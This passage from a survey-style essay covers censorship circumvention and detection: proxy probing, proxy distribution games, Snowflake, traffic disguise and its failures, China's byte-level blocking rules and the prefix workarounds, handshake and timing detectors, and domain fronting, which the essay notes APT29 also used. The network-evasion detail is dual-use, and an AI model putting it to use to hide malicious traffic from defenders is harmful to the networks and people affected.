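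Frolov and colleagues suggested that proxies should keep reading after an error and let the prober close the connection first. OutlineVPN's developers made that change in the next version. It removes the thresholds that gave proxies away, but a server that accepts anything and never replies is still a little odd, since a typical web server answers a strange request with an error message or its default page. Frolov and Wustrow therefore proposed hiding the proxy behind a popular application, such as a web server, so that a prober without the secret gets an ordinary response. Several tools adopted the idea.

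How much this probing achieved is less clear. Alice and colleagues used 63 machines in five countries as clients and servers, and the firewall blocked only three of them, although it had probed many intensively. They suggest that officials may decide by hand when to block suspected servers, which would fit users' reports of waves of blocking around political anniversaries and congresses. Alternatively, the probes may have failed against most of the software in the tests, since all three blocked servers ran less common versions of Shadowsocks. The researchers also found that splitting the client's first message into smaller packets stopped the probing within hours, but the method caused some connections to fail and was itself easy to notice. Wu, Sippe and colleagues report in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* that by November 2021 the firewall could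 block fully encrypted traffic by passive inspection alone.

### Giving addresses to users and not to the censor

A secret handshake doesn't protect a bridge from a censor who requests its address as an ordinary user would, because the secret comes with the address. Nasr, Farhang and colleagues (2019), in *Enemy At the Gateways*, call this the insider attack. Tor gave each client at most three bridge addresses per request and told clients apart by their IP and email addresses, but China still managed to list all of Tor's bridges within a month.

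Raising the price of each address doesn't solve the problem by itself. One early proposal made users solve a computational puzzle for each proxy, but its designers found that a censor could discover 95% of 100,000 proxies by solving 300,000 puzzles. A simple model gives the same answer. If each puzzle reveals one of n proxies at random, a censor who solves k puzzles should find this share of them:

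share found ≈ 1 − e^(−k/n)

A censor that solves three times as many puzzles as there are proxies (k/n = 3) finds 95% of the proxies. A state can easily do this, and a puzzle hard enough to deter it would also deter users with old phones.

Nasr and colleagues instead treat proxy distribution as a game adapted from a method for matching students to colleges. Clients are the students and proxies are the colleges, each with a limited number of places. The distributor ranks the clients for each proxy and the proxies for each client, using information such as the client's past behavior. Every client applies to its first choice. Each proxy provisionally accepts the highest-ranked applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until no client has an application left to make. The result is stable, meaning that no client and proxy rank each other above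 their assigned matches.

The censor must also decide when to block the proxies it finds. Blocking a proxy as soon as one of its agents learns the address makes that agent's record look worse, and the distributor may then give the agent less useful proxies, so the censor may do better to leave some proxies alone for a while. In simulations, the matching method kept more users connected than rBridge, an earlier scheme in which users earn credit while their bridges stay unblocked and spend it on new ones. But the model assumes that the censor can learn addresses only by asking for them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that no distribution scheme works if the censor can also identify proxies from network traffic.

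Invitation schemes use social ties to make it harder for a censor's agents to join. In Proximax, trusted users invite others, and the distributor keeps a tree of who invited whom. A branch gains trust while its proxies stay available and loses it when the censor blocks them, so an agent who gets proxies blocked also reduces trust in the person who invited them. *Salmon* (Douglas et al., 2016) proposed a related system meant to withstand a censor with China's resources. But a record of invitations also shows who uses a forbidden tool and who invited them. Lox, a 2023 design, also lets users whose proxies stay up invite others, but it aims to protect this social graph. Invitation schemes do little for newcomers who don't know an existing user.

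Snowflake, which the Tor Project runs, takes nearly the opposite approach and doesn't try to stop a censor from collecting addresses. Volunteers run small proxies in a web browser or an Android app. A central server pairs each user with one available proxy, first come, first served, as long as the routers at both ends allow a direct connection. About half the proxies leave the network every 24 hours, so most of a censor's list would soon be out of date. In 2024, Snowflake had at least 80,000 different proxy addresses a day for about 40,000 users.

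*The Game Has Changed* (Fares, Fulsundar and Hopper, 2026) tested this approach by simulation. In the model, up to 10% of new clients were the censor's agents, and a quarter of clients and proxies left at every step. One censor blocked each proxy as soon as it learned of it, while another used the strategy that Nasr and colleagues had calculated to be best. Neither kept many users out for long, since more than 90% of the clients that had to wait for a proxy got one at the next step. The supply of volunteers mattered more than the censor's strategy. A shortage of proxies, even with no blocking, left more users unconnected than either censor did when proxies were plentiful.

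They then gave the censor the ability that Nasr and colleagues had excluded. In a "zig-zag" attack, the censor starts with a few known proxies, finds the clients that connect to them, looks for other proxies those clients use, and repeats. Leaked documents show that a product of Geedge Networks, the Chinese filtering contractor, supports something similar. Against the matching method, the attack soon found almost every proxy, but it eventually blocked about half of the innocent servers in the simulation too. A "profiling" censor did better without sending in any agents. It counted how often its detector flagged connections to each server over several steps, and blocked servers that passed a threshold. With a detector that caught 99% of proxy connections and wrongly flagged 0.1% of others, it cut off nearly all users within 30 steps and eventually blocked about 3% of innocent servers.

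Snowflake held up much better in both cases because its proxies rarely lasted long enough to build up a record. More than 95% of its users could still connect at the end of the zig-zag simulation. But these results depend on assumed detection rates and on a censor that blocks proxies by address. The real Snowflake has suffered outages when censors recognised and blocked its connections directly, as Fares and colleagues note. Their simulation also leaves out the channel through which users reach the broker, and that channel has to resist blocking too.

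### One working proxy or thousands

Claim 1, that the side needing only one success has the advantage, holds up fairly well for a single skilled user. Someone who rents a server abroad, keeps its address private and runs well-designed software doesn't have to trust a distributor, and most of the Shadowsocks servers in the 2020 tests survived heavy probing. Keeping the address private was often enough when combined with a good disguise, though the fate of the unadvertised Tor bridges shows that it wasn't enough alone.

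For a tool that serves the public, the censor is often the side that needs only one success. Suppose m users share a proxy and a fraction f of all users are agents. If the distributor assigns users at random, the chance that the proxy has no agent among its users is

(1 − f)^m

When one user in ten is a censor's agent, a proxy with a single user has a 90% chance of escaping discovery, but a proxy with 40 users has only about a 1.5% chance. Ranking and invitations are meant to improve these odds by grouping agents together or keeping them out. Snowflake assigns one user to each proxy, so an agent who learns an address takes one proxy from one potential user. But it needs at least as many proxies as simultaneous users, and because the proxies all use the same kind of connection, a censor with one good detector can still cut off every user in the country at once.

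## Can traffic be disguised well enough to pass inspection?

A censor that can recognise a tool's traffic can block it without a list of the tool's proxies. Encryption alone doesn't prevent recognition, because details of the encrypted connection can still stand out, as Tor's TLS messages did. Developers therefore add traffic obfuscation, which changes how a connection looks from outside. They have tried making traffic look random, imitating an allowed protocol, and carrying the traffic inside a real session of an allowed application.

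### Three kinds of disguise

Like obfs2 and obfs3, Tor's obfs4 makes traffic look random, so a filter has no fixed pattern to match. It also adds random padding and can add random delays. Each server has its own pattern of packet sizes and timing, so a censor that learns one server's pattern can't use it to find the rest. But as Dixon and colleagues point out, this disguise works only if the censor blocks what it recognises and lets everything else through. An allowlist would stop obfs4, because random bytes don't match any approved protocol.

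SkypeMorph, another Tor transport, imitated a Skype video call. The user's client and the bridge logged in to the real Skype and exchanged addresses and encryption keys in text messages. The client called the bridge and hung up. Both ends then closed Skype and sent Tor's traffic directly to each other, in packets with the sizes and timing of a recorded call.

FreeWave runs Skype and hides its data in the voice or video of a real call, so an inspector who checks whether the traffic is Skype will find that it is. But both ends must run the application and fit their data into whatever it sends, which makes the method hard to combine with existing proxies. The hidden data may also give the packets slightly unusual sizes, although a censor would probably have to analyse many connections to notice.

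### What an imitation has to reproduce

*The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) examined SkypeMorph and two similar systems, StegoTorus and CensorSpoofer. It found that even the operator of a single Wi-Fi access point, after watching one session, could tell each system's traffic from the real traffic it imitated.

A genuine Skype call sent its video over UDP, a protocol that doesn't resend lost packets, and kept a second connection open for control messages over TCP, which does. SkypeMorph and StegoTorus copied the sizes and timing of the video packets but left out the control connection. Adding a dummy one wouldn't have been enough, because it wouldn't have been linked to the video as a real one is. When researchers dropped a few video packets from a real call, the control connection became much busier, and when they closed the control connection, the call ended at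 once.

StegoTorus could also pose as a web server, so the researchers sent it nine kinds of request. It reported success when they asked for a page that didn't exist, and it didn't answer six of the other requests. CensorSpoofer had a flaw that nobody could fix. It sent its data under the forged address of an uninvolved computer, so the censor's test messages went to that computer, and CensorSpoofer never received them and couldn't reply.

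An imitation must also match how the protocol responds to a poor connection, how many calls a typical user makes, and the bugs of one particular version of the software. People in mainland China used a special version of Skype with built-in surveillance, so even a perfect copy of the international version would have stood out there. Houmansadr and colleagues concluded that imitation was "fundamentally flawed" and that a partial imitation was worse than none. Recognising ordinary Tor from its traffic patterns took fairly sophisticated analysis of several connections, but briefly observing one connection was enough to recognise SkypeMorph. The researchers recommended running the real protocol instead, as FreeWave does.

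This reverses claim 1, that the side needing only one success has the advantage. The circumventor is still the attacker but must copy every detail correctly, while the censor needs to find only one discrepancy. Suppose a protocol has 50 observable features and a developer has a 98% chance of copying each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of copying all 50 correctly is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

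A discrepancy helps a censor pick out disguised traffic only if ordinary traffic seldom shows it. Houmansadr and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would flag genuine Skype calls or web servers. Dixon and colleagues report that later researchers did, and found that some of the tests would wrongly flag 37% of ordinary traffic if a censor applied them naively, although others caused little collateral damage. None of the three systems was in real use, so the study showed only what a censor could detect.

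### How China blocked traffic that looks random

Random-looking traffic avoids the problem of imperfect copying because it doesn't imitate anything. But its randomness is a sign of circumvention, and the Great Firewall had already used that sign to choose which servers to probe. On November 6, 2021, two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, users in China began to report that the Great Firewall was blocking their servers for Shadowsocks and a similar tool, VMess.

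Wu and colleagues worked out how by sending specially made packets from rented servers in Beijing to others in San Francisco. The firewall had no definition of a circumvention tool. It looked for reasons to spare a connection and treated whatever remained as suspect. It examined only the first data packet from the client, and let the connection continue if any of these conditions held:

1. The bytes contained, on average, at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones among their eight bits. Random data averages 4.
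2. The first six bytes were all printable characters, meaning unaccented letters, digits, punctuation and spaces.
3. More than half of the bytes were printable.
4. More than 20 printable bytes came in a row.
5. The opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP, the protocol for web pages.

To find the first rule, the researchers sent packets that repeated a single byte 100 times, and tried all 256 possible bytes. Forty of them led to blocking, and all forty had exactly four bits set to 1. Another 30 bytes also have four bits set to 1 but weren't blocked. Those 30 are all printable characters, which led the researchers to the next three rules. The firewall made no similar exception for packets that contained only Chinese text. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because connections rarely open with Chinese text, or because checking for it would have added too much complexity.

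To estimate the collateral damage, the researchers simulated the rules on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, where they expected almost no circumvention traffic. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them. The firewall reduced the harm by applying the rules only to certain data centers, mostly ones where anyone can rent a server. Of the 5.5 million internet addresses they tested, 98% were unaffected. In the affected ranges, a suspect connection had a 26.3% chance of triggering a block.

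That was still enough to make a proxy nearly unusable, because browsing requires many connections and each block cut the user off from that port on the server for up to three minutes. The chance that ten connections in a row would escape blocking was (1 − 0.263)^10, or about 5%.

In more than 99% of the tests, the firewall blocked the server without probing it first. Wu and colleagues think the censor turned to passive detection partly because Shadowsocks and similar tools could by then withstand probes.

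Developers used these exemptions to get past the firewall. Each Shadowsocks connection begins with 16 or 32 random bytes that help set up the encryption. If the client made the first six printable, or copied the first three from TLS, the firewall let the connection through. The server needed no changes, and three development teams added the option within a day of hearing about it on January 13, 2022. A second fix, released that October, added enough ones or zeros to move a packet's average number of ones per byte outside the blocked range, then shuffled all the bits in an order that only the client and server could reproduce. This made packets at most about 17.6% larger.

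Wu and colleagues called the first fix a stopgap, since the censor could skip the opening bytes and test the rest. Yet both fixes reportedly still worked in February 2023. They also helped in Iran, where one provider was completely blocked until it turned on a version of the first fix, and then served 850,000 users a day. In a later talk, Wu and colleagues said this form of blocking in China ended on March 15, 2023, so the simple fix had lasted for most of the campaign. Three bytes borrowed from TLS are a hopeless imitation by the standards of *The Parrot is Dead*, but they passed the test the censor was using.

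### The move to TLS

When censors began blocking random-looking traffic, many developers responded by putting their tunnels inside TLS, the encryption protocol that protects most of the web. A censor can't block TLS outright without also blocking much of the legitimate web. *obfsgen* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how the most popular tunnels, including Trojan, VLESS and NaiveProxy, have converged on TLS. These tools borrow from the TLS software of common browsers, so their bytes contain little that a censor could use to tell them apart from ordinary web traffic.

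The Great Firewall began blocking such tunnels on a large scale on October 3, 2022. According to GFW Report's *Large scale blocking of TLS-based censorship circumvention tools in China*, more than 100 users soon reported blocked servers running Trojan, VLESS and several related tools, but nobody reported a blocked NaiveProxy server. Haldane and Shen, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, linked the blocking to the Communist Party congress later that month.

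At first the firewall usually blocked only the port that the tunnel used. If the user switched ports, it might block the server's whole address. In a few cases a web browser could still connect to a port that the circumvention tool could no longer reach. GFW Report took this as strong evidence that the firewall could identify the tools and wasn't just blocking popular hosting companies. It suspected that details of the tools' opening TLS messages had given them away, but hadn't tested this. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) cites earlier reports that blocking campaigns in China and Russia relied on patterns inherent to tunnelling. Both explanations are plausible. Developers can fix the opening messages by copying a browser's more exactly, but traffic shape, meaning the sizes, timing and directions of packets, is much harder to change.

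### A handshake inside the tunnel

A browser and a website start a TLS connection with a handshake, a short exchange of messages. When the browser uses a tunnel, the tunnel adds its own layer of encryption to this handshake, so a censor can't read it. But the added encryption hardly changes the sizes of the messages, which form a distinctive sequence. The browser sends between about 200 and 550 bytes, the website may answer with several thousand, and the browser sends another short message.

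*Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for TLS handshakes carried inside proxy connections. The researchers trained it on ordinary TLS handshakes, so a censor could do the same without collecting samples of any circumvention tool's traffic. If a connection itself used TLS, the detector ignored the opening handshake and looked for another in the packets that followed.

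It applied two tests. One sorted packets by direction into four size ranges and compared the frequency of each run of three packets with the frequencies in known handshakes. The other grouped consecutive packets travelling in the same direction into bursts and measured how far their sizes were from those of a typical handshake:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of burst sizes, μ is the average list for real handshakes, and C measures how much each burst's size varies and how the sizes vary together. Dividing by this variation gives less weight to an unusual size in a burst whose size often varies widely, such as the website's long reply. The detector flagged a connection only if it passed both tests.

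The researchers ran the detector for 30 days at Merit, an American internet provider with more than a million users. The detector examined over 110 million ordinary connections and the researchers' own traffic from 23 proxy configurations.

| Tool | Proxy connections detected | Ordinary connections wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowsocks | 85% | 0.05% |
| VMess | 77% | 0.05% |
| VLESS over TLS | 75% | 0.05% |
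| Trojan over TLS | 74% | 0.05% |
| XTLS-Vision, which pads heavily | 51% | 0.20% |
| obfs4 | 44% | 0.61% of those whose protocol was unidentified |
| VMess, up to eight streams sharing a connection | 17% | 0.05% |

A censor could miss a quarter of the connections with little consequence, because a browsing session can create hundreds of them and catching one is enough to learn the proxy's address and block it. Even so, Xue and colleagues warn against calling these tools "broken", partly because ordinary connections are so much more common that most of those flagged would probably still be ordinary.

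### A reply that takes too long

A proxy also changes the timing of a connection. When the user's computer sends a packet to a website directly, the website's server first acknowledges the packet and then replies. Both messages travel the same distance, so the gap between them is mainly the time the server needs to prepare its answer. With a proxy, the acknowledgement comes from the proxy, but the reply has to come from the website beyond it. To a censor watching between the user and the proxy, the gap is therefore approximately

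gap ≈ round trip from proxy to website + time the website needs to answer

*The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (Xue, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) used this gap to detect proxies. It set a threshold of 15 milliseconds, which corresponds to roughly 600 miles between the proxy and the website. About 95% of the gaps in direct connections were shorter than this, compared with about half of those in simulated proxy connections. One long gap is therefore about ten times as likely with a proxy as without (50% against 5%), while a short gap is only about half as likely (50% against 95%). The detector multiplied these ratios as a connection went on and flagged the connection once the product was high enough. Gaps in the same connection aren't independent, so the detector also corrected for this.

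The researchers opened 5,000 popular websites through proxies in Atlanta, Singapore and Amsterdam, from clients in five cities. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary connections at Merit, the detector caught only 17% to 23% of the proxy connections, because large companies store copies of many popular sites close to the proxies. But opening one website usually creates dozens of connections, and the detector caught at least one of them in 71% to 83% of visits. The results were almost the same for every tool except obfs4.

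A false positive rate of 1% is much higher than the nested-handshake detector's. But a third of these false positives were connections on the standard port for encrypted email, so a censor could perhaps avoid many of them by exempting email.

### Why padding and delay fall short

Developers usually respond to this kind of analysis by adding padding, and sometimes delay. Padding does make detection harder. For VMess inside two further protocols, it reduced the detection rate from 86% to 69%. The trouble is that a tunnel's bursts are already too large and its replies already too late. If an ordinary burst has b bytes and tunnelling adds h, then p bytes of padding produce

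b + h + p ≥ b + h > b

The padded burst is further from the ordinary size than before. Delay has the same effect on timing.

The 2024 study by Xue and colleagues examined what happens just after a TLS tunnel's visible handshake. An ordinary browser would normally send a short request at this point and receive the page, but a browser using the tunnel has to complete the nested handshake first. A censor could therefore clear any connection that had fewer than 2.5 round trips at this stage, by the study's measure, and a first burst under 300 bytes. In theory this would clear 82.5% of ordinary connections but only 1.5% of proxied ones, leaving the censor far fewer to analyse closely. Padding only adds bytes, so it could not move a tunnel into the cleared group.

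The delay that obfs4 added made the proxy easier to detect by timing. The proxy's operating system still acknowledged packets promptly while obfs4 held back the data, so the gap between acknowledgement and reply grew. A proxy can shorten the gap by delaying its acknowledgements, but Xue and colleagues warn that this is unusual enough to become a fingerprint itself.

Multiplexing, which sends several streams of data through one connection, works better because packets from other streams interrupt the nested handshake. Letting just two streams share a connection reduced the detection rate for VMess from 77% to 23%. But when only one stream is active, the handshake pattern is as visible as before. Multiplexing also can't remove the extra round trips that a tunnel needs.

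The underlying difficulty, according to the 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues, is that nearly all deployed tools can pad or delay an application's data but can't send anything while the application is idle. A tool with its own schedule could send dummy packets during idle periods and hold real data until the next scheduled packet, so that its traffic followed the pattern of ordinary traffic. Developers have begun to generate such schedules with machine learning. These schedules add traffic and slow browsing.

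### Laboratory detectors and deployed ones

Known censors have generally used much simpler tests than these. Michael Tschantz and colleagues argued in 2016 that censors care more about avoiding false positives than about catching every proxy. Wu and colleagues point out that the firewall fits this view, since it blocks only about a quarter of suspect connections, and only in some data centers. Hussain and colleagues note that censors have identified and blocked tools from the first data packet alone, whereas the nested-handshake detector waits for 25 packets. Storing that many packets for every connection across a national border takes a lot of memory and computation. In 2025 Xue and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed a censor using deep learning to classify live traffic.

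However, observers can easily miss a more advanced system. They usually infer a censor's methods from what it blocks, so they may see no trace of a detector that officials are still testing or using only to collect addresses. In 2022, GFW Report could establish within days that China was blocking TLS tunnels, but not which feature of the traffic the censor used to identify them.

Censors also seem to be getting closer to using the detection methods that researchers develop. Hussain and colleagues report that leaked code from Geedge Networks uses packet sizes and directions to identify circumvention tools. Lantern (2026), which develops one of those tools, summarises leaked notes from the MESA Lab on the 2024 nested-handshake study. The lab's reader estimated that the Great Firewall could accept a false positive rate below 0.6%, which the study's detector easily achieved for most of the tools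 it was tested on. The notes also list three obstacles to using the detector: the study's researchers hadn't published their code, multiplexing greatly reduced the detection rate, and nobody had tested the method on UDP traffic.

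## Why did hiding behind large cloud companies work, and why did it stop?

However well traffic is disguised, a censor that recognizes it can block the server at the other end. For several years, domain fronting deterred this by putting the proxy behind servers that the censor's own economy needed, so blocking them would have done too much economic damage. Fifield, Lan and colleagues (2015), in *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting*, reported that the circumvention tools Tor, Lantern and Psiphon were using it to connect thousands of people a day and carry many terabytes a month.

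### One name outside, another inside

Fronting uses a content delivery network (CDN), a company's worldwide system of servers that handle requests for thousands of customers at once. Many websites rent space on these networks.

1. The user's software looks up an allowed site on the network, such as www.google.com, and opens a TLS connection to it. The censor can read the site's name in the DNS query, in the SNI field and usually in the server's certificate.
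2. Once encryption has begun, the software sends a web request. Every such request names the wanted site in a line called the Host header. An ordinary browser repeats the name from the SNI field here, but the circumvention tool names a different customer of the same network.
3. The network's server decrypts the request and passes it to the customer in the Host header, without comparing the two names.
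4. That customer is a proxy, which fetches the blocked page and returns it by the same route.

The censor sees a visit to Google. The cloud company sees both names and the user's address, but if the proxy leads into Tor, another layer of encryption hides what the user is reading. To stop the traffic by address or name, the censor has to block the front site for everyone.

Nothing in this arrangement is secret, so a censor gains little by posing as a user to collect addresses. In *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship*, Fifield (2017) argues that the useful question about any circumvention tool is "what does it cost to block?" This idea predates the technique. In 2004, *How to Achieve Blocking Resistance for Existing Systems* described a hypothetical in which foreigners could reach American web pages only through a single encrypted node, which a censor would have to block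 entirely or not at all.

### What meek cost to run

Tor's version, meek, cuts Tor's traffic into web requests of up to a few kilobytes. A web server can only reply to requests, so the user's software keeps sending them, some of them empty, so that the proxy can send data back. The software also passed its requests through a real browser so that its opening TLS messages would match the browser's.

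Tor's main release first included meek in October 2014, and within a week the number of simultaneous users rose from 50 to 500. By April 2015 it was about 2,000. Fifield then repaired a slow component, and the number of users reached 6,000 in two weeks. According to *Summary of meek's costs, April 2015* (2015), meek moved over 10 terabytes that month. Google and Amazon charged $1,672 for their part of the service, and a grant from Microsoft covered the rest.

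For much of the period from 2014 to 2016, cost limited meek more than censors did. CDNs charge their customers for every gigabyte, and meek's bills grew from $1,519 in 2014 to $17,446 in 2015 and $26,141 in 2016. From May 2015, Fifield slowed the service so that fewer people would use it. When the operators raised the speed limit about threefold in January 2016, the number of users jumped to 15,000 before settling near 10,000. At that level, the 2016 bills came to about 22 cents a month per simultaneous user.

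In June 2014 China blocked all of Google's services, a step Fifield had thought too damaging for any censor to sustain. The more likely motive was Google's move to encrypted search, which defeated keyword filtering. Tor still needed other fronts, so it added Amazon and Microsoft. In January 2016 China blocked the address of one of Microsoft's servers, which made thousands of unrelated domain names unreachable. Four days later the server moved to the next address and worked again.

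Makers of commercial firewalls were more precise. A Cyberoam product blocked a connection only if it named one of meek's three front sites and its opening TLS message matched Firefox 38, the browser that meek was then imitating. That version was a year old and by one count made up only 0.38% of desktop browsers, so the rule affected few other people. It also stopped working as soon as meek changed either feature. By the end of 2017, the only national block of meek that Fifield knew of was in Kazakhstan, and the evidence for it was one anonymous collaborator's reports. When users in China reported trouble with obfs4 and Shadowsocks in October 2017, meek kept working and its users there roughly doubled.

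### Hackers behind the same front

In May 2016 Google suspended the account that carried meek, for an unspecified violation of its terms. Fifield's enquiries went unanswered, but a month later an unofficial contact told him that someone had been using the service to control hacked computers. Security researchers later identified the culprit as APT29, also called Cozy Bear, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Its malware installed a back door that the hackers could reach through Tor, and used meek to disguise the connection. The hackers used the cloud account that Tor's supporters were paying for instead of opening their own.

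A security team watching the victim's network would have seen computers connecting to Google. Like a national censor, the team had to cut its users off from Google or let the traffic through. The same technique can hide a banned newspaper from a government and a spy from a company's security team, and a cloud provider can't easily permit one use without the other.

### Russia's campaign against Telegram

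The messaging app Telegram refused to give Russia's security services its encryption keys, and on April 13, 2018 a Moscow court allowed the government to block it. Telegram responded by moving its traffic among rented cloud addresses. Like domain fronting, this relies on the censor's reluctance to block a large provider, but it differs in that the addresses themselves change.

Roskomnadzor was more willing to block cloud addresses than Telegram might have hoped. Meduza (2018) counted more than 655,000 Amazon addresses blocked on April 16, the first day. Two days later the total exceeded 15 million, according to Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018). Juri (2018), a network operator, put it at 18.9 million on April 20, including ranges belonging to Microsoft, DigitalOcean and several European hosting companies. The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative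 in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) cites an estimate that around 400 Russian businesses had trouble with payments, data storage and other online systems.

Telegram still worked for most Russians on May 8, when the regulator began to retreat by unblocking six ranges of Google addresses, as Meduza's *Russia’s federal censor unblocks several million Google IP addresses* (2018) reports. In January 2019 it unblocked 2.7 million Amazon addresses after finding that Telegram had stopped using them "a long time ago", according to TASS's *Russian media watchdog unblocks 2.7 mln IP addresses belonging to Amazon*. Meduza's *Russia gives up and unblocks Telegram* (2020) dates the end of the ban to June 2020, when Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, claimed 30 million users in Russia. The truce later broke down, and in July 2026 the FSB, Russia's security service, charged Durov in a case about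 aiding terrorism, as Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026) reports.

### Why Google and Amazon withdrew

Google and Amazon both moved against domain fronting in April 2018. The dates don't fit well, at least for Google, with one paper's claim that Russia coerced Google, Amazon and Microsoft into ending Telegram's use of the technique. Lantern's *Domain fronting*, a digest of research on the subject, repeats that claim.

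Signal, another encrypted messaging app, had fronted through google.com for a year and a half to reach users in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It couldn't do the same in Iran, because Google refused requests from there under its reading of American sanctions. *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018), a post by Signal's founder, says that policy groups pressed Google to change this in early 2018. The lobbying drew the attention of Google's leaders, who began to debate whether to provide cover for sites that whole countries wanted to block. A month later Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that fronting would end.

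Fronting to App Engine, the Google service that meek and Signal had used, failed on April 13 (Fifield, 2018, *Domain fronting to App Engine stopped working*). The mass blocking over Telegram began three days later, so it can't have caused Google's decision. A comment in the same thread on Tor's bug tracker (cypherpunks, 2018) points to evidence that Signal knew of the change by March 27.

Earlier Russian pressure might have contributed. In March the regulator had told internet providers to try blocking 15 million addresses, most of them Amazon's, to stop the walkie-talkie app Zello. TorrentFreak (2018) reports that Amazon then asked Zello to stop using its platform to get around blocks. Zello moved to Google, and Russia blacklisted 286 Google addresses, but apparently only after Google had given Signal notice.

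Google publicly gave only a technical explanation. In a statement that CircleID (2018) reproduces, the company said fronting had "never been a supported feature" and had worked only because of a quirk in its software, which a planned update removed. Moxie0's account could still be true, since a company can plan an update for political reasons. The change was also narrower than the statement implies. In the discussion that Fifield started, another developer found that a request could still enter through Gmail and reach YouTube, or enter through one cloud customer and reach another. But it could no longer enter through one of Google's own sites and reach a customer's server, the route that had made blocking so disruptive.

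Russian pressure is a more plausible cause in Amazon's case. On April 25 Roskomnadzor complained that its talks with Amazon had produced no results, and on April 27 Amazon announced that it would stop fronting on CloudFront, its CDN. But Amazon had another reason to act. It had just learned that Signal, after losing Google, planned to front through Souq.com, a shopping site that Amazon owned. Signal develops its software in public, and Amazon's staff saw the change when someone posted it to a popular technology forum. Amazon warned that it would suspend Signal's account immediately if Signal used other companies' domains without permission. Signal replied publicly that it used only its own certificate and didn't falsify where its traffic came from.

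Amazon's announcement, *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests*, gives three reasons for blocking domain fronting: malware could use it to evade blocks, no customer wants a stranger "masquerading as their innocent, ordinary domain", and the practice already broke Amazon's terms. The announcement doesn't mention Russia or censorship. A year later, Amazon's *Continually Enhancing Domain Security on Amazon CloudFront* reported that enforcement had been harder than expected because some mismatched names are legitimate. Amazon's eventual rule rejects a request only if the certificate and the requested site belong to different accounts.

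Whatever their motives for ending fronting, the companies had little commercial reason to allow it. Meek's largest recorded monthly payment to Amazon was $2,299. The newspaper Kommersant estimated in April 2018 that the American technology companies could lose $1 billion by the end of the year if Russia's blocks continued. Fronting had deterred censors because blocking it would cause collateral damage, but much of that damage would fall on the provider, which had never agreed to take the risk.

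### What is left of it

Microsoft allowed fronting until 2021, and Fastly, another large CDN, banned it in early 2024, but enforcement is uneven. Lantern's digest lists Google, Fastly, Vercel and Netlify as networks that still routed requests by the Host header in May 2026, whatever name was in the SNI field. Amazon's Lambda service also allowed a form of fronting early that year, while Microsoft's equivalent rejected it. Networks that still allow fronting could later block it. One tool that uses these gaps to connect from Iran needed 20 releases in under five months, partly because its list of working name pairs goes out of date whenever a provider rearranges its servers.

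Developers now use fronting mainly for short set-up messages. Snowflake, for example, fronts only the exchange that matches a user with a volunteer's proxy. This keeps the bill small. MassBrowser's developers put the cost of fronting that tool's set-up traffic at about a tenth of a cent per active user per month. But relying on fronting for set-up also means that one company's decision can stop new connections to thousands of proxies. Fifield noticed Google's change in 2018 because traffic to Snowflake's bridge had fallen to zero. Researchers have since proposed sending these messages through email, push notifications or cloud storage, so that losing one provider would matter less.

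Encrypted Client Hello hides a site's name in a similar way, but with the provider's consent. The browser sends a message that shows a name shared by many of the provider's customers and contains the real site's name, encrypted with a key that the provider publishes through DNS. A censor that reads only the visible name must again choose between blocking many sites and blocking none. However, the censor can see that a connection uses Encrypted Client Hello, and it can interfere with the DNS lookup that supplies the key.

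China blocks Encrypted SNI, and its attacks on encrypted DNS make the newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, harder to use. In November 2024, a month after the large CDN Cloudflare turned Encrypted Client Hello on by default, Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced that its filtering boxes were restricting it and advised site owners to switch it off or move to a Russian provider. Providers are less likely to treat a standard as a mistake that needs fixing, but they can still disable it or drop a customer.

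### Forecasting a contest with a third party in it

A forecaster who had followed only the technical contest would have been too optimistic about fronting in early 2018. Censors had understood it for years but had mostly failed to single it out, and its main weakness seemed to be the cost of bandwidth. Yet the censors who had blocked Signal "didn't have to do anything but wait," as moxie0 wrote. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, the attacker's success could collapse without any change in the attacker's investment (A) or the defender's (D), because the cloud companies changed the function that relates those investments to the attacker's success.

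The companies' behaviour had given warning that fronting might not last. Cloudflare stopped fronting in 2015, soon after a newspaper article about the technique quoted its chief executive. Google's revised terms that year seemed to prohibit proxies, and it suspended meek in 2016. Dixon and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that fronting relied on an undocumented feature that companies might remove. These signs didn't show when fronting would end, but they were good reason to doubt that it would keep working for as long as it was hard to detect. A forecast about a method that depends on a provider needs to estimate separately whether the provider will keep allowing it, based on whether it has knowingly agreed to the use, what it earns from it, and what a government or an embarrassed customer could make it lose.

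## How far do wrongful blocks hold a censor back?

Domain fronting relied on censors' reluctance to block innocent traffic along with the proxies. The same reluctance limits how a censor can use an imperfect detector. Ordinary connections vastly outnumber proxy connections, so even a small error rate can produce more wrongful blocks than correct ones.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 1,000,000 connections cross a border and 1,000 of them go to proxies. A detector that catches 85% of proxy connections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones will flag 850 proxy connections and 9,990 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 0.01% instead, there are about 100 false alarms and 89% of its flags are right. In general,

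share of flags that are right = t ÷ (t + f × λ)

where t is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate, and λ is the number of ordinary connections for every proxy connection, here 999. The answer also changes with the number of people who use proxies.

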